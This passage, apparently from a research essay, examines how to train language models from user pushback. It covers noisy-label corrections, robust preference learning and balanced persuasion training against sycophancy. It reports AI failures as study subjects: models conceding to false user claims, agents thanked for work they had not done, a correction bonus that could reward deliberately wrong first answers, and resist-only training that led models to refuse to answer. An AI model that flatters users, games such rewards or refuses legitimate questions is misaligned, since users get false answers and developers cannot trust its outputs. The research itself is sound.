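| 1 | From satisfaction labels for WildChat messages, plus examples of silence | Reacted plainly to the outcome | Four at 34–59, one at 6 |
| 2 | From a larger model's labels, including labels for sarcasm and polite disappointment | Reacted more as people do | Two at 55 and 57, three at 0–3 |
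| 3 | As version 2, but it first asks whether the message is a clear verdict on the result | Reacted more as people do | Four at 53–60, one at 0 |

Version 2 failed on polite farewells. In one case the model had bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave the attempt the highest rating, with 92% confidence. All three collapsed runs had trained on farewells like this on the first night.

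Version 3 abstains unless it is at least 80% confident that the message is a clear verdict and at least 70% confident of the rating. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of farewells and polite complaints for approval, compared with 15.8% for version 2, but it also recognized fewer real acceptances (59% against 70%). The comparison is biased in favor of version 3, because Kongsilp built it after seeing version 2 fail, and its labeling guide contains a farewell almost identical to one that version 2 had misclassified.

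Abstaining left the model with few examples to learn from. In the four surviving runs, version 3 accepted about 2 attempts a day, compared with 20 for the true outcome. At most 10% of the accepted attempts were failures, yet the scores fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Kongsilp doesn't know why, and the shortage of examples doesn't obviously explain the drop, because runs with version 1 had even fewer and mostly held their gains for two weeks.

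Across 97 two-week shopping runs, the model's final score tended to be lower when more of the accepted attempts were failures. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 means exactly opposite orderings. This overstates the effect of bad examples, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures for the judge to accept. The correlation also includes the runs judged by the true outcome, which all had clean examples and high scores, and without them it is −0.61. The outcomes of runs that trained on a failure on the first night are better evidence, because all the runs were still at about the same level then.

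Version 3 was also the reader in Kongsilp's customer-service tasks, where 80% of the accepted attempts were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. It interpreted the customers' thanks correctly. The customers were sincerely grateful because they couldn't see that the agent hadn't done the work.

### From mistaken praise to mistaken pushback

These customers praised failures, which is the opposite error from rejecting right answers. Kongsilp's shoppers never complained about a purchase that was exactly right, so the shopping runs don't test mistaken pushback directly.

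The main limit is still that a reader can't recover information the user never had. Someone who wrongly believes that February 1900 had 29 days may write the same complaint as someone who has checked a calendar and found a real error.

Abstention probably helps less against mistaken pushback than against polite farewells. A farewell is not clear evidence about the result, so version 3 could learn to abstain on it. But "That's wrong" is a clear verdict, and the reader would keep it whether or not the user was right. Abstention would still remove vague doubts, sarcasm and changed requests, which are poor evidence of error.

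An accepted failure and a mistaken complaint may also do different amounts of damage. An accepted failure gives the model a bad attempt to imitate. A mistaken complaint makes the model less likely to give a right answer, but it doesn't specify a replacement unless the user names one or the developer pairs the answer with a concession.

### Asking a judge model

A developer can also have a judge model decide whether the disputed answer was wrong, much as gpt-oss-120b identified unjustified complaints about refusals in WildReward's data. Suppose the judge flags 60% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If 300 of 1,000 complaints are valid, keeping only those about flagged answers leaves 180 valid complaints and 35 mistaken ones, which raises the valid share from 30% to about 84%.

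The problem is that the judge discards 120 valid complaints because it fails to recognize the errors they point out. If the judge learned from much the same text as the model being trained, the two probably share many of these errors, and users' complaints may be the only sign of them. The filter then removes the complaints the model could have learned the most from. A developer who evaluates the trained model with the same judge won't notice the loss.

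Kongsilp tested the extreme case, in which the shopping model judged its own attempts. Its average score rose to 55 in the first week and fell to 27 by day 14. Letting it also read the user's reaction didn't help. In year-long runs where it did so, the score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, while a run judged by the true outcome ended at 61. Between 17% and 47% of the attempts these self-judging models accepted were failures. Bad judgment may not be the only cause of the decline, because the self-judging models also trained on second attempts and preference pairs, which the runs judged by the true outcome did not have.

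A judge from a different developer should share fewer of the model's errors. If two such judges disagree, the developer can discard the complaint or pay for an independent check. This doesn't remove the errors that both judges make, or the preference for certain styles that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in automated judging.

### Agreement among many users

If many people see the same answer, a developer can look at how many of them object, so that one person's slip or misreading counts for little.

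The number of users needed depends on how differently they react to right and wrong answers. In Huang's data, users pushed back on 23.8% of the challenges rated incorrect and 19.3% of those rated correct. A developer would need about 900 independent users for a single answer to tell these rates apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction. For endorsements, the rates were 12.2% and 7.2%, which would require about 370 users. If users objected to 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, 11 or 12 users would be enough.

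Few chatbot answers have hundreds of readers, because people phrase questions differently and the model's wording varies. A developer could group answers that make the same claim, but careless grouping would combine answers about different facts.

Agreement among users doesn't filter out misconceptions they share. People who think 1900 was a leap year will object to the correct answer that February 1900 had 28 days, and they will accept 29. On this question, a correct answer can therefore be more likely to draw pushback than a wrong one.

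Such beliefs can survive a direct correction. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), participants rated false statements after reading a model's response to them. When the response explicitly refuted the statement, German speakers rated it inaccurate 43.8% of the time and English speakers 46.7%. When the response contradicted it only indirectly, both groups did so about 29% of the time. The responses averaged 47 lines, with the contradiction in two or three of them, so some participants may have missed it. Those who didn't rate a statement inaccurate didn't necessarily believe it, and not everyone who believed it would have complained. Still, a developer can't assume that a model's correct answer will convince most users.

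### Keeping a record of each user

Some users judge answers better than others, and a developer who knew which ones could give their complaints more weight. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate the reliability of paid annotators who compare pairs of answers. Their method, RGPO, estimates the correct preference for each pair, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and then uses those preferences to re-estimate each annotator's error rates. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle, and training then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

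In DPO training on comparisons from 227 annotators, RGPO raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 46.6%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The calculation treats annotators' errors as independent once the true preference is known. If most annotators share a misconception, their agreement raises their reliability scores and lowers those of annotators who know better. The lowest scores went mainly to annotators who had labeled very few pairs.

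Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, adapt the idea to ordinary users, who sometimes see two answers side by side and pick one. In their version, one answer comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Careful users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often than users who click at random. If a share *p* of people would prefer the stronger model's answer to a given prompt, the method assumes that a particular user picks it with probability

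1/2 + *η*(*p* − 1/2),

where *η* is that user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 choices each and trained a model on the choices of the 80% who seemed most attentive. In their main tests, it beat the untrained model 1 to 6 percentage points more often than a model trained on everyone's choices.

This approach can remove careless users, but not mistaken ones. The formula assumes that no user does worse than clicking at random, but someone with a misconception does worse than random on that subject. The simulated users had no misconceptions. Each user was also equally attentive on every subject, an assumption that Cai and Li suggest relaxing.

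Another method, *RE-PO* (2025), gives less weight to annotators who keep disagreeing with the preferences of the model being trained. That could discount an expert who objects each time the model repeats an error.

A user's reliability also depends on the subject. A nurse may judge answers about medication very well but answers about tax law poorly. To measure this, a developer would need independent checks of many complaints by the same person on the same subject, but WildChat has only about five conversations per IP address. Even if 20 complaints from one user were checked and 30% were valid, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points.

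Such a record also intrudes on users' privacy. The company must link a person's conversations over months and store what they ask about, along with a grade for how much they know about medicine, law or politics. This profile remains even if the company later deletes the text of the conversations.

The grades could be unfair, too. New users have no record, and a judge model may underrate people who write in a second language. If grades depend on agreement with others, people with accurate but uncommon knowledge will lose influence. The model would then learn mostly from frequent users with conventional views. Grading groups of users would require less personal data, but it would mean judging individuals by their group.

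### Correcting the loss instead of the labels

A developer who knows how often users err can keep every complaint and correct for the mistakes on average. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows how. Suppose a model is trained to predict whether an answer is right, and receives a penalty, called the loss, for each prediction that doesn't match its label. Let *ℓ*_right be the loss if the true label is "right" and *ℓ*_wrong the loss if it is "wrong". The developer sees only whether the user pushed back, and so needs two substitute losses, *L*_push and *L*_silent, that on average equal the loss for the true label.

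Users push back on a share *a* of right answers and a share *h* of wrong ones, so the substitutes must satisfy

*a* · *L*_push + (1 − *a*) · *L*_silent = *ℓ*_right

*h* · *L*_push + (1 − *h*) · *L*_silent = *ℓ*_wrong.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

*L*_push − *L*_silent = (*ℓ*_wrong − *ℓ*_right) / (*h* − *a*),

and the full solution is

*L*_push = ((1 − *a*) · *ℓ*_wrong − (1 − *h*) · *ℓ*_right) / (*h* − *a*)

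*L*_silent = (*h* · *ℓ*_right − *a* · *ℓ*_wrong) / (*h* − *a*).

Both losses divide by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. With Huang's rates for challenges, 23.8% and 19.3%, the difference is 0.045, so the correction multiplies by about 22:

*L*_push ≈ 17.9 · *ℓ*_wrong − 16.9 · *ℓ*_right

*L*_silent ≈ 5.3 · *ℓ*_right − 4.3 · *ℓ*_wrong.

These large terms cancel over a huge dataset but not in a small batch. Among right answers, the variance that pushback adds to the loss is

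*a*(1 − *a*) · (*ℓ*_wrong − *ℓ*_right)² / (*h* − *a*)².

The factor of 22 is squared in the variance, which makes the variance nearly 500 times larger. A developer would need about 7,700 right answers to reduce the random error in the average loss to a tenth of the gap between *ℓ*_wrong and *ℓ*_right. With a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, 39 would be enough.

Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy on synthetic data with 40% of the labels corrupted. If the corruption affects both classes equally, the correction multiplies by only 5. They also propose a simpler method that weights the two labels differently. With Huang's rates, each complaint would count about 3.6 times as much as each silence. This method avoids the negative terms, but its accuracy guarantee still divides by half the difference between *h* and *a*, so the guarantee also weakens as the two rates approach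 each other.

The developer must also know the rates, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the bottleneck in applying such corrections. Huang's confidence interval for challenges allows a likelihood ratio from about 0.9 to 1.7. The correction divides by zero at a ratio of 1, and below 1 a lack of pushback would be the sign of an error. Natarajan and colleagues chose the rates by testing different values on held-out data, but such a test is hard to trust if the held-out labels also come from users. Independently checking a random sample of answers, with and without pushback, would give a sounder estimate.

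### When the errors depend on disagreement

The correction assumes that users object to all right answers at one rate and to all wrong answers at another. In Huang's data, the rates also depended on whether the model had challenged or endorsed the user's claim.

Suppose a developer overlooks this and uses one pair of rates for everything. If users push back on some group of answers at a true rate *q*, the average corrected loss for that group is

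*ℓ*_right + *w* · (*ℓ*_wrong − *ℓ*_right), where *w* = (*q* − *a*) / (*h* − *a*).

A weight *w* of 0 treats the answers as right, and a weight of 1 treats them as wrong. If challenges and endorsements are equally common among both right and wrong answers, the pooled false-alarm rate is 13.25% and the pooled hit rate is 18%. The weights are then:

| Model's reply | True pushback rate | Correct weight | Weight after the pooled correction |
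|---|---|---|---|
| Correct challenge | 19.3% | 0 | 1.3 |
| Incorrect challenge | 23.8% | 1 | 2.2 |
| Correct endorsement | 7.2% | 0 | −1.3 |
| Incorrect endorsement | 12.2% | 1 | −0.2 |

The correction scores a model as wrong when it rightly contradicts a user and as right when it agrees with a false claim. More data won't remove these errors, because they are in the averages that training would approach with unlimited data. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to agree with its users.

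Using separate rates for challenges and endorsements fixes this mistake, but each correction still multiplies by 20 or more. The rates also vary within each group, for example between topics people know well and topics with popular misconceptions.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) extends the theory to error rates that vary between examples. The correction then needs the hit rate and the false-alarm rate for every example. Where the two rates are equal, the label carries no information about whether the answer is right, and no correction can recover any. The theory excludes these examples, as well as those where right answers draw more pushback than wrong ones, as may happen with questions about leap years.

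They also prove that a model can learn the right classification without knowing the error rates if each label is more likely to be correct than not and mistakes are equally common for both classes on any given example. Pushback doesn't meet these conditions. In Huang's data on challenges, users stayed silent about 76% of incorrect answers but objected to only 19% of correct ones.

### Robust preference learning

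Similar corrections exist for preference pairs. Robust DPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, assumes that each pair is in the wrong order with probability *ε*. It combines the loss for the recorded order with the loss for the reverse order:

((1 − *ε*) · *L*_recorded − *ε* · *L*_reversed) / (1 − 2*ε*).

According to the guide, values of *ε* from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation, but pairs built from pushback can be in the wrong order much more often. If a developer always marks the answer given after a correction as the better one, then in the earlier example with 70% mistaken corrections, 20% of GPT-4o's pairs with exactly one right answer would be in the wrong order, and the formula multiplies by only about 1.7. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the share is 53%, which makes the denominator slightly negative and the result extremely sensitive to small errors in the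 estimate. For SmolLM3-3B it is 70%, and the formula in effect reverses every pair. Reversing them would improve the data if the 70% estimate were right, but would make it worse if only 45% of the pairs were really in the wrong order.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) defend against someone who reverses labels on purpose. In the simplified models they analyze, reversing a pair changes the training signal by an amount that is fixed for that pair and is larger when the two answers' features differ more. A developer can therefore calculate in advance which pairs could do the most damage. Their method, Trim-K, drops the *K* most influential pairs without trying to identify the reversed ones. A gentler version only reduces the weight of those pairs.

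The guarantee covers any set of up to *K* reversed pairs, so it doesn't assume that users err independently. It is therefore more relevant to shared misconceptions than methods that rely on agreement. But the dropped pairs may have been correct and informative, and some reversed pairs may remain. If a fifth of all pairs are reversed and the developer drops a fifth, up to a quarter of the remaining pairs could still be reversed. If more than half are reversed and the developer drops that many, all of the remaining pairs could be reversed. The method therefore suits data with a small number of damaging errors. Yang, Xu and Lai have only preliminary results for models outside the simplified class.

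*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a reversed label depend on the prompt and the two answers. That should suit pushback better than a single error rate, since users make more mistakes on some questions than on others. However, the method attributes reversals mainly to outside causes, such as distraction or tampering, and treats people's underlying preferences as the truth to recover. If most users sincerely prefer the incorrect answer that February 1900 had 29 days, the method gives no basis for treating their labels as errors.

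## How can a model be trained to accept valid corrections and resist mistaken ones?

A developer can use questions with known answers to teach a model how to respond to pushback, instead of trying to recover clean labels from real complaints with filters and corrected losses. The model should change its answer when the user's message gives it good reason to, and otherwise keep it.

### The ideal response

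An ideal reader would apply Bayes' rule to the user's message as before, multiplying the odds that the answer is wrong by the message's likelihood ratio. The starting odds would now come from the model's own confidence in its answer.

Suppose the model is 85% sure of an answer and the user writes "Are you sure?" If users ask this 1.5 times as often after wrong answers as after correct ones, the model's confidence should fall to 79%. The model should recheck the answer if it can, but it shouldn't abandon the answer because of the question alone. Even a fall below 50% wouldn't by itself justify switching, because the user hasn't suggested an alternative and the original answer may still be the most probable one.

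Suppose the model is 95% sure that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*, and the user replies that *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The model can check this by doing the multiplication. If it gets such a check wrong once in 1,000 times, a confirmed counterexample has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 and raises the probability that the claim is false from 5% to about 98%.

If the user had written that *n* = 39 gives 41 × 39, the check would have failed, because the formula gives 1,601 and the product is 1,599. The model would then have had little reason to drop its claim, even though the claim is false. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) likewise judge an update by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct.

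Training can still reward correct answers. Over many examples, a model gets the most answers right by choosing the most probable answer given each user message. This teaches the right habits only if user messages in training are about as reliable as those the model will receive in use.

*BASIL* (2025) measures how far a user's stated belief shifts a model's probabilities and whether the shift moves them further from the Bayesian answer. It also attributes the same belief to a third party, which separates the effect of the claim from the effect of the user holding it.

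Models don't defer only to users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, by taking questions the models had answered correctly and adding a claim in favor of a wrong option. Sources that seemed credible, such as experts, changed the models' answers more often than users did, and a source's influence grew with its stated record of accuracy. It made little difference whether the models expected the user or only a private grader to see the answer. Much of the problem may therefore be that models give unsupported claims too much weight, rather than that they are trying to please.

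### Pushback on right and wrong answers alike

Instructions may not be enough to fix this. In *Room to Reconsider*, a system prompt telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason lowered its flip rate only from 7.9% to 7.3%, which could be chance. A developer can train the behavior directly:

1. The model answers a question with a known answer.
2. A simulated user pushes back, whether or not the answer is right. Some messages express only doubt, while others propose an answer or offer evidence.
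3. The model reconsiders and gives a final answer.
4. A program compares the final answer with the known one. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, however satisfied the user seems.

The training data must include both valid and mistaken pushback. Suppose every pushback message proposes an answer, and that answer is right if the pushback is valid. The table compares the average reward of three strategies. In the third, the model weighs the evidence imperfectly, accepting 80% of valid corrections and 10% of mistaken ones.

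| Valid share of the pushback | Always keep the answer | Always adopt the user's answer | Weigh the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 30% | 70% | 30% | 87% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 80% |

The easiest way to earn full reward is to ignore users if all the pushback is mistaken, and to obey them if all of it is valid. Weighing the evidence earns the most only when between about 11% and 82% of the pushback is valid. That range would be wider for a model that judges evidence better, but a model that is just starting to learn may never develop that skill if a simpler habit earns more reward.

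In *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2023) taught a 7-billion-parameter model to repair its own reasoning. When the training data contained too many repairs, the model also tried to improve answers that were already right. In their main experiments, repairs made up 43% of the data.

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, an early attempt to train against sycophancy, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then added a fictional user whose agreement or disagreement was unrelated to the truth. Before this training, Google's Flan-PaLM models rejected absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 but tended to accept them when the user did. Afterward, the larger models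 rejected them almost every time. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, accepted all of them, perhaps because it couldn't tell true claims from false ones.

Wei and colleagues removed every claim from the training data that the model misclassified when no user opinion was present. They reasoned that a model can't learn to separate truth from opinion on claims it can't classify correctly, and without this filter a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically. But the filter also removed every case in which the user could have corrected the model, so the remaining examples taught it that users' opinions carry no information. The test with sums couldn't reveal whether the model had become too resistant to correction, because the user was wrong every time and a model that always contradicted users would have scored perfectly.

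### Persuasion-balanced training

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) included both valid and mistaken corrections. They had two small models debate trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, a model wrote several replies under different instructions, such as to argue from logic or to resist persuasion, and the debate branched from each one. A reply earned one point if its answer was right, plus one for every right answer later in its branch. Two replies to the same message formed a preference pair if their answers and scores differed.

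Most of these pairs favored resisting, so the researchers discarded some of them to balance the set. They then fine-tuned models on the better replies and applied DPO to the pairs. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B gave the right answer after a debating partner argued against a right or a wrong one:

| Training | Partner argues against a right answer | Partner argues against a wrong answer | Average |
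|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Balanced training made models better at both accepting valid corrections and resisting mistaken ones, and raised selectivity from about 16 points to 49. Training models only to resist nearly stopped them from accepting valid corrections. It also failed to protect right answers on average, partly because some of these models learned to refuse to answer.

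Testing with only false arguments would have hidden much of this damage. In such a test by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, the original model adopted misinformation in 61% of cases, compared with 23% after balanced training and 15% after training to resist. In a separate test using the follow-up "Are you sure?", the original model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, while the model with balanced training stayed at 73%.

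The researchers also examined how the smaller Llama-3.1-8B decided whether to switch answers after balanced training. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its decision with 96% accuracy, while how confident the partner sounded had no significant effect. Relying on these probabilities rather than the partner's confidence is sensible, but it also means that a model with a strongly held misconception will reject a valid correction. The debating partners were other models discussing trivia, so the result may not carry over to real users.

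*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) found the same contrast with questions about safety. A model trained with DPO only to resist mistaken corrections abandoned 0.67% of its right answers but accepted only 1.22% of valid corrections. Training a model both to resist mistaken corrections and to accept valid ones raised accuracy after misleading arguments from 4% to 77%, and the model still accepted 70% of valid corrections.

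### Changing right answers, or changing nothing

When users express only doubt, the model has to find any error itself. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to do this on math problems. After every attempt, right or wrong, they used the same message to tell the model that there might be an error and ask it to fix any.

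| Training | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30% | 10% |
| Successful repairs | 55.4% | 41.2% | 35% | 12% |
| Successful repairs, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 4% | 6% |
| Wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 7% | 11% |
| The same pairs, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
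| SCoRe (reinforcement learning) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 2% | 15% |

Training on examples of successful repairs taught the model to change its answers, including more than a third of its right ones. When examples in which a right answer stays right were added, the model changed fewer right answers but also fixed half as many wrong ones. With the paired solutions, adding such examples stopped the model from revising any answers.

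Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar problem. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward by learning to get the first answer right and then repeating it, so it never needs to learn how to revise. Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe to make this shortcut less attractive. It first trains the second answer while keeping first answers close to the original model's, which leaves errors to repair. It then trains both answers and adds a bonus of

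*α* · (*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A repair earns *α*, and spoiling a right answer costs *α*. Without this bonus, the gain from the first answer to the second shrank from 4.4 points to 2.6.

The bonus can reward a model for making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it. Kumar and colleagues recommend an *α* above 1. If *α* is 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn only 2. Their model doesn't seem to have learned to do this, since its first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, but a developer who uses such a bonus should monitor that accuracy.

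The researchers also found that fine-tuning on a fixed set of errors made a model better at correcting those errors but worse at correcting its own. Old chat logs, which contain other models' mistakes, are therefore a poor substitute for new answers from the model being trained.

### Simulated users who are right too often

If a simulated user complains mainly when the model is wrong, as Huang's main simulator did, the model learns that complaints are reliable. Suppose the model is right on 80% of the training questions, and the simulated user complains about 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Then 56% of the complaints are valid, so the model learns that any complaint means its answer is probably wrong. If real users complain only 1.5 times as often about wrong answers as about right ones, 27% of their complaints will be valid, and the model will give up too many right answers.

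One remedy is to decide at random during training, before the model answers, whether the user will object. The objection alone then carries no information about whether the answer was correct, so the model has to rely on the content of the message. A model trained this way will slightly undervalue real complaints, but the loss should be small because the likelihood ratios in Huang's data are close to 1.

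Giving the simulator better examples is less promising. When Huang showed it real users' replies to similar answers, its overall rate of pushback moved closer to theirs, but unlike real users, it still didn't object more after being contradicted. To generate mistaken pushback, a developer should therefore choose the false belief in advance and discard any message in which the simulator corrects it. The developer should also match the length and tone of the arguments for true and false claims, or the model may learn to recognize better writing instead of better evidence.

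The mix of valid and mistaken pushback in the training data also matters. If half of the pushback is valid in training but only 30% is valid in use, the model will overestimate the odds that a user is right by a factor of 7/3. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of models that process audio, used three examples of misleading feedback for every corrective one. That ratio is close to the rough estimate from Huang's data that 70% of pushback is mistaken.

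### Does an agreement penalty need to know which beliefs are false?

Developers who train with a learned reward model can also correct its preference for agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues propose the reward

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *λ* · *A*(*x*, *y*) · *false*(*x*).

Here *A* is 1 if the reply agrees with the user, and *false* is 1 if the user's belief is false. The smallest penalty that keeps training from making agreement with that belief more frequent is

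*λ* = max(0, (1/β) · log(*M*_concede / *M*_hold)),

where *M*_concede and *M*_hold are the averages from the covariance theorem. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that meet this condition, the penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training.

In the earlier example with a 1-point bonus for conceding, the penalty is 1, and the concession rate stays at 20% instead of rising to 40%. The method only prevents an increase, so a model that concedes too often before training will still do so afterward.

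The formula requires the developer to know which beliefs are false. Suppose a model accepts 80% of valid corrections and its reward favors neither accepting nor rejecting them. If the developer drops *false*(*x*) and penalizes all agreement by 1 point, training at strength 1 cuts the acceptance rate to about 60%.

The penalty therefore can't separate valid complaints from mistaken ones in a chat log, where nobody knows which users are wrong. On questions with known answers, the developer can apply the penalty but could also reward correctness directly. The penalty is most useful when the reward model also scores other qualities the developer wants to keep, such as clarity. Shapira and colleagues suggest using one penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, since calculating a separate value for each would take a lot of compute and the values might not generalize.

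The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, because models often apologize while keeping their claim, and training may exploit a detector's mistakes. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* tested a related idea, using a simple classifier to detect signs of sycophancy in the reward model's internal activations. Penalizing those signs reduced sycophancy in several open models. But if such a classifier responds to agreement in general, the penalty will also discourage the model from accepting valid corrections. Shapira and colleagues haven't yet trained a model with their own version.

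### Room to reason before answering

*Room to Reconsider* measured how much reply length matters by challenging four open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and capping their replies at different lengths. In the table below, MMLU is a broad set of exam questions and ARC is a set of science questions.

| Model and questions | Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy (points) |
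|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 256 tokens | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
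| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

Longer replies mainly led the models to correct more wrong answers, and had much less effect on how many right answers they abandoned. A test that cuts replies short can therefore make pushback look harmful when it would help a model with room to reason. Even with the long limit, though, OLMo-2-7B lost 1.2 points on ARC, which could be chance. Its initial accuracy was 76.6%, just above the 74.2% at which the answers it corrected would have balanced the ones it abandoned.

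The challenge itself may have contributed little to the gains. The models had to give their first answer as a single letter without any reasoning, so some of the improvement probably came from letting them reason. The study did not compare the challenge with a neutral request to reconsider. It also used only multiple-choice questions, one bare challenge and models with at most 8 billion parameters.

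Even with the long reply limit, Qwen3-4B gave up 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned at least 90% probability. Balanced pushback training should still allow full replies, because a model with no room to reason during training can learn only whether to switch answers, not how to check them.

### Why steering can make a model stubborn

Some researchers try to reduce sycophancy with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs and requires no retraining. *Room to Reconsider* used a vector that made Qwen3-4B more likely to keep its answers. When the vector was strong enough, accuracy didn't change, but the share of right answers the model abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero and the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%.

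In that test, the model had to answer without reasoning. When replies were short, the internal signals that distinguished errors a model corrected from errors it didn't also helped predict which right answers it would abandon, but they didn't when replies were long. Steering might therefore be more selective when a model can reason, but the evidence is thin. In the only steering test that let the model write its own reply, up to 256 tokens long, the vector worked no better than a random one.

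Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found a similar side effect when they disabled some of the weights in two open models. They identified weights that contributed to agreement with users' unsupported claims, excluded those most important for ordinary answers, and set 1,000 of the rest to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from experts, reference works and software tools. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from such sources, about a third of the weights they selected were the same as in the first search.

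Prompts that warned against sycophancy also made frontier models less responsive to reliable sources. Similarly, Claude Opus 5 adopted fewer suggestions than Claude Sonnet 5 both from users and from a source described as trustworthy. On a set in which half of the suggestions were right, Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the same suggestions came from the trustworthy source, the rates were 27% and 98%.

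Newer work tries to address both failures. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), for example, steers a model's attention away from social pressure and toward evidence.

Another option is to steer only when the first answer is probably right. *Room to Reconsider* tested this with a gate, a classifier that estimates whether the answer is correct. A perfect gate would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.5 for Qwen3-8B. The actual gates raised it by at most 0.4 and 1.0 points, respectively.

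Such a gate rated a right answer above a wrong one about 81% of the time. A gate of roughly this quality might correctly classify three quarters of right answers and three quarters of wrong ones. If the model is right 66% of the time, about 39% of the answers the gate marks as wrong would be right. The method can't protect right answers that the gate fails to recognize, and these are likely to include answers that contradict shared misconceptions.

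### When the model cannot tell who is right

Sometimes a model checks its work and still can't tell whether the user is right. In that case, it should give the answer it finds most probable and say how uncertain it is. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't teach this, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer.

A developer can also have the model state a probability *q* that its answer is right and reward it with

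1 − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is a version of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the true probability is 79%, saying 79% earns 0.83 on average, while saying 99% earns 0.79 and saying 50% earns 0.75. The model therefore does best by reporting its actual confidence.

The reply should also make clear whether the answer has changed. OLMo-2-7B opened 80% of its replies on MMLU with a concession such as "You're right", even though it abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers. It would be more helpful to recheck the answer, show the reasoning and say what evidence would change it. The user can then dispute a particular step or supply the missing fact, which is far more informative than repeating "That's wrong."

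If a user objects that February 1900 had 29 days, for instance, the model can show how the Gregorian rule for century years gives 28. It can add that the month had 29 days in countries that still used the Julian calendar, such as Russia. A user reading a Russian diary from 1900 can then say so, which gives the model a good reason to change its answer.
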